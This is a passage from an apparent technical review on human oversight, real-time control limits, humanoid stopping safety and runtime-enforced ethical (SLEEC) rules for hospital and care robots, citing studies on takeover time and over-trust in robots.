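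The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system has the knowledge and ability to act. That person must understand what the system can and cannot do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. On a ward, this may take several people, because the knowledge is split between the manufacturer's engineer, who knows how hard the robot arm can push, and the nurse, who knows which patients have trouble swallowing.

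Calvert turns these ideas into nine operational principles, two of which are tracking and tracing themselves. The other seven could apply to a hospital delivery robot as follows:

| Principle | Application to a delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Distinguish people close to the robot's operation from those further away | The nurse can stop a delivery; the manufacturer limits the arm's force; the regulator sets the rules for both |
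| Consider the whole system | The hospital tests the robot together with its lifts, doors, wireless network and staffing |
| Use the concept for both design and evaluation | The hospital checks who can intervene before it buys the robot, and again after months of use |
| Keep updating the technology and the people | Engineers revise the software after near misses, and nurses receive new training |
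| Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Patients, porters, cleaners and families help to set the requirements |
| Define how people and the robot share control | A written plan states who may redirect the robot and who takes over if it gets stuck |
| Provide redundancy | A stop button on the robot works when the network fails, and a second person covers unanswered alarms |

Calvert added redundancy from related work because the original theory did not include it. He derived the principles from literature on weapons, driving and healthcare, and did not test them on a working robot. His framework also excludes the technical design needed for tracking. A hospital could therefore assign every role in the table and still have a robot that misreads refusals.

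The engineer Mary Cummings raised a more basic objection in 2019. Writing about weapons, she argued that certifying the machine may be more useful than insisting on human control, because people make mistakes with automation and machines outperform them at some tasks. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, since the certifier becomes one of the people to whom the system's behaviour can be traced. But certification helps patients only if the certifier's tests predict how the robot will behave on a ward.

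### Passing control between person and robot

Many robots work partly on their own and partly under human control. Reinmund and colleagues use the term variable autonomy for robots whose level of autonomy changes during operation in response to their circumstances. A rescue robot might obey a remote operator while its radio link is good and continue alone when the link fails.

A designer has to decide whether the operator, the robot or both can start a change of control. If only the operator can, they must notice when the robot needs help, but if only the robot can, it may hand over to someone who is busy. In mixed-initiative designs, either can start the change. One experiment in the review found that this improved performance in simulated navigation compared with leaving the choice to the operator.

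The designer must also choose what triggers the change, such as a difficult task, a tired operator, a fault in the robot or an unfamiliar environment. Fixing the changes in advance makes the robot more predictable, which suits regulated settings, but leaves it less able to adapt.

Handovers can fail when a person who has had nothing to do for a long time becomes less vigilant and loses track of what is happening around the robot. The robot may then return control before she is ready, or she may take control when she cannot do the task well. Reinmund and colleagues cite Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to be able to take over when needed. A supervisor whose robot needs help only twice a year gets little practice at taking over.

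Evidence on how to prevent these failures is limited. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers, most of which tested robots in simulations or artificial physical settings. At least 11 experiments relied on university students and another five on members of the research team. The studies concentrated on operators and neglected passengers and bystanders. Some researchers took the number of changes between levels of autonomy as a sign of trust, while others took it as a sign of efficiency.

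### How long a person needs to take over

The best-known measurements of takeover time come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People who were busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more. Drivers react faster in emergencies, but they are already at the controls, whereas a nurse supervising a robot may be in another room.

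A joint controller that runs once a millisecond sends 1,900 commands in 1.9 seconds and 25,700 in 25.7 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel between 1.9 and 25.7 metres in the same time. Human review therefore has to take place at different points for different decisions:

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot may offer drinks to a patient who has trouble swallowing | Minutes or more | Approve or refuse beforehand |
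| How to get past a blocked corridor | Several seconds, if the robot can wait safely | Choose during the delivery |
| Whether to withdraw a refused cup | About 1 second | The patient can push it away; a remote supervisor will usually be too late |
| Which torque to send after contact | 1 millisecond | Set limits beforehand and examine the log afterwards |

A robot can gain time for human review by stopping, if stopping is safe. In the Cruise crash, for example, the remote staff could have made a real decision if the software had kept the car still until they gave permission.

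A person can control faster decisions by setting limits in advance. In a proposal for weapons that Calvert describes, Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "boxed autonomy", because a person confines the system to an operational box. On a ward, the box might consist of permitted rooms, a maximum speed and a maximum force. The proposal also includes "supervised autonomy", in which people monitor the system and intervene when required, and "denied autonomy", in which a person controls every critical event. Neither of these two can work for a decision that takes a millisecond.

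### When people trust a robot too much

Even a person with enough time may accept a robot's advice without good reason. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an influential experiment on this problem. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled an "Emergency Guide Robot" that led each person to a conference room. In some cases, the robot first entered the wrong room and went round in circles.

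The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

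The other volunteers took part in variations with more obvious faults. Some heard an experimenter announce that the robot had broken down, and others saw it point to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit.

An online experiment by some of the same researchers had a very different result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to escape from a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide as they chose. Some robots took a roundabout route, and others stopped where there was no exit. After such a failure, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot in the next round.

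The settings may explain the difference. The Georgia Tech team suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that a feeling of real danger increases trust, possibly because people shift responsibility to the robot. The maze also gave people a clear choice after an obvious failure. People may lose trust in a failing robot only after they realise that it has failed. In pilot tests, the team had to drop several faults because participants did not recognise them. Some people followed a robot that kept searching the wrong places for more than 15 minutes.

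Later experiments found over-trust outside emergencies. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people judge whether briefly shown images had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, which said it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for initial judgements overall. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

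Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the care robot's work. In *Who Should I Believe?*, they showed 176 people a video in which a robot told a user to take medicine at 4 p.m., although the user remembered 5 p.m. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. Nobody told participants which time was correct, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. They were also judging someone else's memory rather than their own.

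Some participants saw a robot that explained itself and showed its records, but this made no significant difference to their choice. It did change whom they blamed for the discrepancy. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user was the most likely cause, for instance through misremembering, compared with 22% of those who saw the more transparent one. Explanations can even increase compliance. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd's movement if it gave an explanation.

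People trust robots more on some subjects than on others. A patient might believe a robot about the time of her next pill but reject its opinion on whether she ought to accept treatment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. These were participants' accounts of their own reasoning, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did.

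Some designers have responded by giving robots less authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites over-trust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of guiding them.

### Whether supervision is more than nominal

There is a good case for keeping a person in the loop. People can often handle situations that a robot's designers did not foresee. For example, a nurse may know that a patient who usually refuses water is unwell today. Requiring human approval also gives the patient someone to question and persuade.

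Critics object that human supervision is often only nominal. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people worked with an automated aid that was right 87% of the time. They accepted 87% of its recommendations overall and 71% of the wrong ones. Explanations increased their trust but did not help them reject bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which used a different task, people followed 68% of wrong recommendations.

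The figures from the first of these studies imply that human review made the results worse. Out of every 100 recommendations from the aid, 13 would be wrong, and people would accept about nine of those and reject four. They would reject 13 recommendations in total, so about nine of the rejected ones would be correct. People would therefore be right at most 82 times out of 100, while the aid alone would be right 87 times. This supports Cummings's argument for certification, at least for tasks where the machine is more accurate and the reviewer has little extra information.

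Asking reviewers to form their own opinion first may not be enough. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study did so and still deferred to a robot that was guessing. Those who kept to their judgement had initially rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed their minds. A nurse with the patient's swallowing assessment in front of her is therefore better placed to overrule the robot than one who sees only its recommendation and an "approve" button.

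A hospital can test whether the nurses who supervise its robots are an effective safeguard. In a training simulation, it could insert wrong recommendations at random and record how many the nurses catch, how quickly they act and how many correct recommendations they reject. If a nurse responsible for six robots misses most of the errors, the hospital could give her fewer robots or better information, or have the robots wait for her decision. Without such changes, her approval does little to protect patients, though she may still take the blame if a patient is hurt.

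## Why ethical requirements are hard to meet in a real-time control loop

Even an attentive nurse cannot review a torque command that lasts a millisecond, so the robot's software has to meet the ethical requirements for decisions this fast, usually while the arm is already moving.

### How far a hand travels while the software decides

Suppose the care robot is moving a cup towards a patient at 1 metre a second when she turns her head away. The cup keeps coming until the software reacts, and the arm then needs some distance to brake:

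distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed of the hand, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is the deceleration. At a speed of 1 metre per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the hand travels 10 centimetres while braking. The delay adds 1 millimetre if the software reacts within one cycle of a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, 10 centimetres if it takes 100 milliseconds, and 1 metre if it takes a second.

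These distances limit the kind of reasoning that each layer can do. The times below are illustrative, since they vary between robots:

| Layer | Time to respond | Travel at 1 m/s before braking | Reasoning that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control | 1 ms | 1 mm | Compare a force or speed with a fixed limit |
| Motion planning | 100 ms | 10 cm | Choose a path that keeps the cup away from her face |
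| Sequencer | A few tenths of a second | Tens of centimetres | Apply a short rule, such as "withdraw after a refusal" |
| Task planner | 1 s or more | 1 m or more | Weigh a refusal against the risk of dehydration |

Designers can give the software more time to reason by slowing the robot's hand, although this makes the service slower. A hand that moves at 1 metre per second travels a metre during one second of computation, but at a tenth of that speed it travels only 10 centimetres. Slowing the hand does not help when the robot must respond to an event it does not control. If a patient slips while the robot is helping her to stand, she may fall before it has worked out how firmly it may grip her.

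The time ethical reasoning takes can also vary. A short list of rules has a predictable maximum running time, but a program that searches for the best compromise between two duties, or a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, may take much longer in some cases than in others. Difficult cases are likely to take the longest. A designer can cut the reasoning off at the deadline, but must then decide what the robot does without an answer. It may push the cup at a patient who has refused it if it carries on, or hold a hot drink over her if it freezes. Choosing this default is therefore an ethical decision, and the default will often apply in the hardest cases.

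Queues between programs add to the delay. If a message that the patient has turned away waits in a queue for 80 milliseconds, the joint controller will send 80 commands in that time, all on schedule but based on her head's previous position.

### Turning ethical terms into sensor readings

A rule can affect the robot only through statements that software can judge true or false, which programmers call predicates. Suppose the robot may offer a drink only if the person in the bed is the right patient, is awake, is sitting up far enough to swallow, has not refused, and is not in the middle of treatment. If the robot judges each of these five predicates correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is:

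0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The robot would misjudge at least one of the five nearly a quarter of the time. To get all five right 99% of the time, it would need to judge each one correctly about 99.8% of the time.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. A dark room, for example, can spoil every judgement that depends on the camera. If each judgement is still 95% accurate, the chance of getting all five right could be anywhere from 75%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. A mistake also doesn't always change what the robot does. If the patient is asleep and the robot wrongly thinks she is lying flat, it will still correctly withhold the drink.

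Engineers can reduce errors by combining several readings. If the robot takes five readings and uses the majority result, a predicate's accuracy rises from 95% to 99.9%, again assuming independent errors. At ten readings a second, however, the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 40 centimetres in that time. Repeated readings also do little to correct errors with a lasting cause, such as a blanket that hides the patient's mouth in all five images.

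Some ethical terms have no obvious sensor reading. No camera can detect indignity, so a designer must choose an observable substitute, such as whether the patient is undressed. According to Zhou and Zhang, China's planned standard for humanoids would require automatic protection in private settings. To comply, a robot would first have to recognise that a setting is private. If it uses its camera to check whether someone is undressed, it has already captured the image it was supposed to avoid. A designer could use the room's location or a low-resolution heat sensor instead, but these would miss a patient who undresses somewhere unexpected.

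### Why two competent teams can build different robots

Winfield and Jirotka describe two problems in giving a machine ethical rules. The philosophical problem is to express ethics in a form that a machine can use, and the engineering problem is to make the machine reason with it.

Two teams could solve both problems competently and still build robots that behave differently. If a robot must respect a refusal, one team might program it to withdraw the cup and not offer another drink until a nurse tells it to. Another might have it ask again after ten minutes, because the patient may have changed her mind and dehydration is dangerous. Each team could justify its rule as respect for the patient, and each robot could pass the tests its own team wrote. The record of reasoning that IEEE 7000 calls for would help a hospital see which rule a team had chosen, but the teams could still disagree about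 which rule is right.

Engineers can interpret a requirement for transparency in different ways. In *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, which discusses machines that act on a person's behalf, such as powered artificial limbs, Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023) define transparency as "transmission of information without degradation". A user of a transparent artificial hand can convey her intention to it, predict its response and sense what it touches. An engineer with this background who reads "the robot shall be transparent" might improve the force feedback, when the person who wrote the requirement wanted a "why" function that explains the robot's actions.

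Guptasarma and Kennedy also describe a conflict between two things users want from an artificial hand, capability and a sense of control. Such a hand often needs some autonomy, because the few signals a user can send do not specify every finger movement. That autonomy makes the hand more capable but can reduce the user's sense of control.

Asking the public does not necessarily settle such conflicts. Winfield and Jirotka cite a survey on driverless cars in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. They wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to ride in ones that protected passengers regardless of the harm to others, and they disapproved of regulations that would enforce the sacrifice. The rule a design team got from these people would therefore depend on whether it consulted them as citizens or as customers.

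### When stopping is dangerous

Much of machine safety depends on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. When someone presses the emergency stop on a typical industrial arm, switches called contactors cut the power and the arm stops. It needs no energy or calculation to stay still. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive assumption. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, a problem they call the "fail-passive gap".

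A humanoid's weight sits high above two small feet, and its motors have to correct every slight lean before it grows. The further the robot tips, the faster gravity tips it:

angular acceleration ≈ (3g / 2L) × angle of lean

This formula applies to a rigid pole of length L at small angles, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 163-centimetre pole that starts with a lean of 1 degree will lean about 10 degrees after one second. A real robot may collapse sooner, because its knees and hips can also give way.

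In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that current humanoids average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. Nearly all have hard outer shells. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or an older person underneath, and they identify stability as the critical bottleneck for safety standards.

A humanoid has to keep its balancing software running to stop safely. Braking too hard can tip it over. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

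Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured these delays with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain detected anyone who entered from the open side, and a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. Detection, processing and transmission normally took no more than about 0.12 seconds. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill, for a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed assumed in the relevant safety standard, would cover almost 1.8 metres in that time, more than the width of the work area. The team also interrupted communication with the robot in 12 trials, and it stopped without falling every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

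A robot that keeps its balance can still hurt someone as it stops. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a G1 humanoid robot that picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They simulated emergency stops from thousands of moments in this task, each bringing the robot to a standing posture with both arms raised alongside its body. The stop ended in a collision or fall from about 28% of moments in the simulated task and 35% of those recorded on the real robot. Typically the legs stayed still while the upper body hit something, because the stopping software did not account for the robot's surroundings. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, which on a hospital ward could be when a patient's face is closest to its hands.

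Current standards leave a gap for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings. ISO is therefore drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about 2028. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, at which the responsible ISO committee reviews it. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version as in preparation since January 2026.

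The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out household and medical robots and refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for non-industrial settings. Even after publication, the draft would not directly cover a humanoid that carries water around a hospital ward.

### Why evidence expires when software learns

Suppose engineers prove that a controller never moves the robot's hand faster than a set limit near a person. The proof covers one function from sensor readings to motor commands and one model of the arm. Retraining changes the function, so the proof no longer applies to the software on the robot. Winfield and Jirotka point out that verification methods typically assume a system will never change its behaviour, so learning is likely to invalidate the verification results.

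Test results have the same weakness. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can calculate the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n for large n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 12 successful stops in Ding and colleagues' experiment are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. If the manufacturer then retrains the balancing software, engineers must repeat the trials unless they can show that the change did not affect stopping.

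Conventional safety parts avoid this problem because engineers can calculate their reliability from component data. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, the two contactors that cut the power have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 2 billion hours, or more than 230,000 years, of operation without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from how many switching cycles a contactor survives, the share of failures that are dangerous and the protection a second contactor gives.

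Nobody has comparable data for the software that keeps the G1 upright, so established methods could cover the light curtain and the safety controller in the experiment, but not the robot's response to the stop command. The robot's onboard computer was also ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating.

A manufacturer can freeze a trained network before sale, but a later change in the robot's surroundings, such as a new hospital floor, could still weaken a safety function that relies on it. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the humanoid could stop safely. In the standard simulation, it correctly identified 88.8% of the unsafe moments. When they raised the friction, the same network identified 74.7%. On the grippier surface, abrupt braking made the robot trip over its own feet in ways the network had not learned to recognise.

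Sun and colleagues argue that their network can still meet the requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial grade of reliability, because a more cautious setting caught over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. That setting also rejected 38% of the safe ones. But Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, write that a monitor trained on data does not alone provide the evidence needed for certification. Their position is stronger because accuracy on simulated moments from a single task does not establish the rate of dangerous failures per hour of use.

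### What developers report about governance

Some requirements go unmet for reasons that have little to do with physics or sensors, such as a developer never specifying who can overrule a system or who reviews its decisions. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review released in November 2026, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) looked for such arrangements in 93 remote-care systems described in papers since 2018. They counted mechanisms such as human oversight, audit trails and ways to override the system, but not data protection alone. For 24 systems (25.8%), they either found no governance mechanism or had too little information to tell.

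The share varied with how much authority the system had:

| What the system could do | Systems | No mechanism found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse, alert or recommend, with people taking any action | 67 | 20 (29.9%) |
| Propose or trigger actions under human authorisation or supervision | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| Act within set rules without immediate confirmation | 8 | 2 (25.0%) |

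The other four systems only collected data, made predictions or passed data on. The figure in the middle row may be low because a developer can hardly describe a system that needs authorisation without saying who gives it. Two of the eight systems that could act by themselves had no documented mechanism, but eight systems are too few to support a general conclusion.

Ragusa and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of a gap in readiness and reporting, not as proof that safeguards were absent. A prototype might have had a stop button that nobody reported, but a hospital that wants to buy the system cannot assess a safeguard without a description of it.

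Only 16 of the 93 systems were robots, and none of these was in sustained use. Four of the other systems were in sustained use, and all four left care decisions to people. Seven systems had been through trials with real users and had one of the two higher levels of authority. All seven had at least one documented mechanism, though the ethics committees that oversee such trials may have required the documentation. The review does not show how common governance is among commercial robots. For example, it discusses ElliQ, a companion robot already sold to older adults, only as a case outside its main group.

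Researchers' priorities may contribute to the gap, since most of the humanoid safety studies that Sárosi reviewed focused on physical harm. However, neither review involved observing engineers at work, so it is unclear how often developers ignore ethical requirements and how often they address them without reporting it in their papers.

The division of work between companies causes a further problem. Ding and colleagues could build a safety system around the G1, but its balancing software was proprietary, and they had no figures for how the software behaves when something goes wrong. A hospital with such a robot would have to answer to patients for it, even though only the manufacturer could examine its most important safety behaviour.

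### Settling ethical questions in advance

People can settle most ethical questions while they design the robot, which is a strong reply to many of these objections. The robot then works as an implicit ethical agent, whose fast loop only has to keep within limits calculated beforehand instead of reasoning about ethics every millisecond.

For example, patients, nurses and engineers might agree that after a patient turns away, the robot's hand may travel no more than 5 centimetres towards her. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the distance formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.37 metres per second. Agreeing on the limit might take months, but the controller only has to compare the requested speed with this maximum in each cycle. The comparison takes a short, fixed time, and engineers can verify it even if a neural network generates the requested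 movements. Winfield and Jirotka likewise see it as an advantage of explicit constraints that they are easier to verify than trained behaviour. Control barrier functions, which a later section explains, apply the same idea to more complicated limits.

Design-time decisions can also meet requirements that do not depend on the situation. Zhou and Zhang report that China's planned standard would require a humanoid's data to be permanently destroyed when its owner scraps the robot. A manufacturer can build in that function, along with a constant notice that the machine is a robot, without the robot having to judge anything.

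The approach works less well when the robot has to work out whether a limit applies. Designers can require the robot to ask before intimate contact, but it still has to recognise when contact is about to become intimate and whether the person has agreed. Any of the sensing errors described above can then cause it to break the rule.

A limit that protects people in one situation can hurt them in another. A cap on grip force that prevents bruises might keep the robot from holding a patient who has started to fall. Sun and colleagues' humanoid had a preset stopping posture, and moving into it caused many of the collisions. Limits on individual movements also cannot prevent harm that builds gradually, such as a lonely patient's growing dependence on the robot.

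Designers can handle some of these cases by approving several sets of limits and having a slower layer select among them. The care robot might have one set for handing over a cup, another for withdrawing it if the patient refuses, and a third for supporting someone who is falling. The fast loop stays simple, and the slower layer has a few tenths of a second to identify the situation. But if it misclassifies a fall as a refusal, the arm will draw back from the falling patient while staying within the limits set for withdrawal.

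## Ethical rules enforced while the robot runs

One way to tell a slower layer how to choose between sets of limits is to write ethical rules that software can follow. Researchers call them SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. Each rule states a default duty, followed by exceptions in a fixed order. A program called a runtime enforcer monitors the robot as it works and changes its behaviour when a rule requires it.

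### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive such rules, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. Stakeholders, who might include users, carers, lawyers and engineers, choose the principles that matter for the task. They then find a concrete proxy for each principle. For example, the user's instructions and consent can stand in for her autonomy. Finally, they match the proxies to the robot's capabilities. This robot can understand speech and open curtains, so one preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

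The stakeholders next ask how the rule could cause harm. The user might be undressed, so they add an exception to protect her privacy. They then examine the new version in the same way. A refusal might upset her badly, so they add another exception. The result is:

- If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why,
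- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Each exception settles a conflict between values. Here privacy outweighs the user's instruction, and preventing distress outweighs privacy. Another group might have told the robot to call a carer instead. Townsend and colleagues ask the stakeholders which principle matters most in the situation, rather than ranking the principles in general. They stop revising a rule when further changes no longer seem to improve it, and they accept that nobody can list every exception.

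A rule can also require new capabilities. The robot cannot follow the exception for distress unless it can detect distress, and software that recognises emotions raises legal concerns. Townsend and colleagues therefore include a rule that the robot must tell the user when it uses such software.

### What "unless" means to a robot

Engineers have to translate these sentences into logic, and "unless" is easy to misread. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." This does not say that Ana misses the meeting if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. The words "in which case" are needed to say what happens then. For a rule with condition C₀, duty O₀ and two exceptions, their translation is:

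- C₀ and not C₁ → O₀
- C₀ and C₁ and not C₂ → O₁
- C₀ and C₁ and C₂ → O₂

A later exception therefore counts only if all the earlier ones are true. This nesting can have surprising results, as a rule from a rehabilitation centre shows. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet. Their rule S2 applies during training sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The exceptions concern patients who did too few repetitions, have already been encouraged, or have physical problems caused by the exercise:

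| Patient has stopped exercising | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | What S2 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Either | Either | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient on screen how to proceed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

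Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then feels a sharp pain in her knee. Under S2, the robot still shows the next exercise, because the condition about physical problems applies only to patients who did too few repetitions and have already been encouraged. If she stops early because of the pain, the robot encourages her before that condition applies.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would avoid needless interruptions and distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's mission logic, the ordinary software that runs the training session, so someone who reviews only the ethical rules will not see how the robot handles an emergency. The enforcer and the mission logic could also interfere with each other, because a duty from the enforcer overrides tasks that the robot has already planned. The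 mission logic would have to end the training session or otherwise disable S2 so that "show the next exercise" could not displace its emergency response.

Their mealtime rule, S5, has the same structure. It alerts a nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only if the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake but not ready to eat, the robot only reminds her to eat, whatever her risk.

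*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language that treats exceptions differently. A single true exception is enough to replace the default duty, and the "outermost" true exception decides what the robot does. If "outermost" means the last one listed, the same wording would make the robot suspend the session and alert a nurse about the painful knee. Troquard and colleagues acknowledge that this other grouping is possible. A nurse and an engineer could therefore approve the same sentence while expecting different behaviour, and working through a table like the one above would reveal the disagreement.

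### Finding conflicts between rules

A team could try to repair S2 by adding a separate rule that suspends the session whenever the patient has a physical problem. The robot would then have two incompatible duties towards the patient with the painful knee. Such conflicts are hard to spot among dozens of rules, so researchers have built tools to find them.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example from ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. After a smoke alarm, ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person agrees, but must not call for four minutes if the person does not. Suppose a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must call within three minutes of her fall, but must not call until four minutes have passed.

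Calinescu and colleagues remove the contradiction by shortening the ban to one minute, so the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet the two-minute deadline. Although the rules are now consistent, taken literally they would still let the robot delay the call for up to a minute during a fire, so the software on the robot also has to give the smoke alarm priority.

The same rule is also flawed on its own. It forbids the robot to call for help unless the person agrees, and an unconscious person cannot agree, so the rule blocks the call when she needs it most. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot then needs a way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, which adds another check that can fail because of sensor errors.

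Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain how a tool can search for such flaws. It translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for a sequence of events satisfying a set of conditions. For each flaw, it asks a different question:

| Flaw | What the solver looks for | The flaw exists if |
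|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | A sequence that triggers the rule and obeys the whole set | It finds none |
| Redundant rule | A sequence that breaks this rule but obeys all the others | It finds none |
| Overly restrictive set | A sequence that includes a necessary behaviour and obeys every rule | It finds none |
| Insufficient set | A sequence that includes a harmful behaviour and obeys every rule | It finds one |

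For example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. Two others require it to signal immediately that it will open them, then do so within 20 minutes. The 30-minute rule is redundant because any robot that obeys the other two also obeys it. If the 20-minute limit were raised to 40, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

Conflicts that arise only in certain situations, such as a fire after a fall, are harder to find. The solver must find a sequence of events after which every possible continuation breaks a rule, and Feng and colleagues' method detects only some of these cases. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing rules that conflict in every situation first, because they also show up as conflicts in particular situations, and fixing redundancies last.

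Feng and colleagues tested their tool, also described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots and a forest drone. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules, then discussed and agreed on them, but the rules still contained 62 flaws. All eight rule writers co-authored the paper, though none had developed the method.

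Tools can also check a robot's design against its rules. In one ALMI design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The tool produced a sequence of events in which the emergency call came after five minutes instead of four, so the engineers could correct the design before deployment.

Checking whether a set of rules implies a particular duty can take a long time, and Troquard and colleagues proved that it is computationally hard in the worst case. A team can do this before deployment, when it doesn't have to finish within a few milliseconds. While the robot is running, its software has already assigned true or false to each condition and only needs to find the branch that applies.

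### From sensor reading to enforced duty

De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time, which works in a repeated cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. Suppose a patient stops after eight of ten repetitions:

1. **Monitor.** The enforcer gets the count from the robot and converts it into the condition "fewer repetitions than expected". In the same way, it converts a room temperature of 26°C or more into "too warm".
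2. **Analyse.** A rule engine evaluates the rules and finds that the exception about encouragement applies.
3. **Plan.** The engine returns the duty "encourage the patient", with any delay, deadline or fallback that the rule specifies.
4. **Execute.** The enforcer translates the duty into tasks, such as speaking a message, and sends them to the robot's own software to carry out.

The robot must be in a stable state before it changes tasks, which can be a problem for machines that cannot always stop safely.

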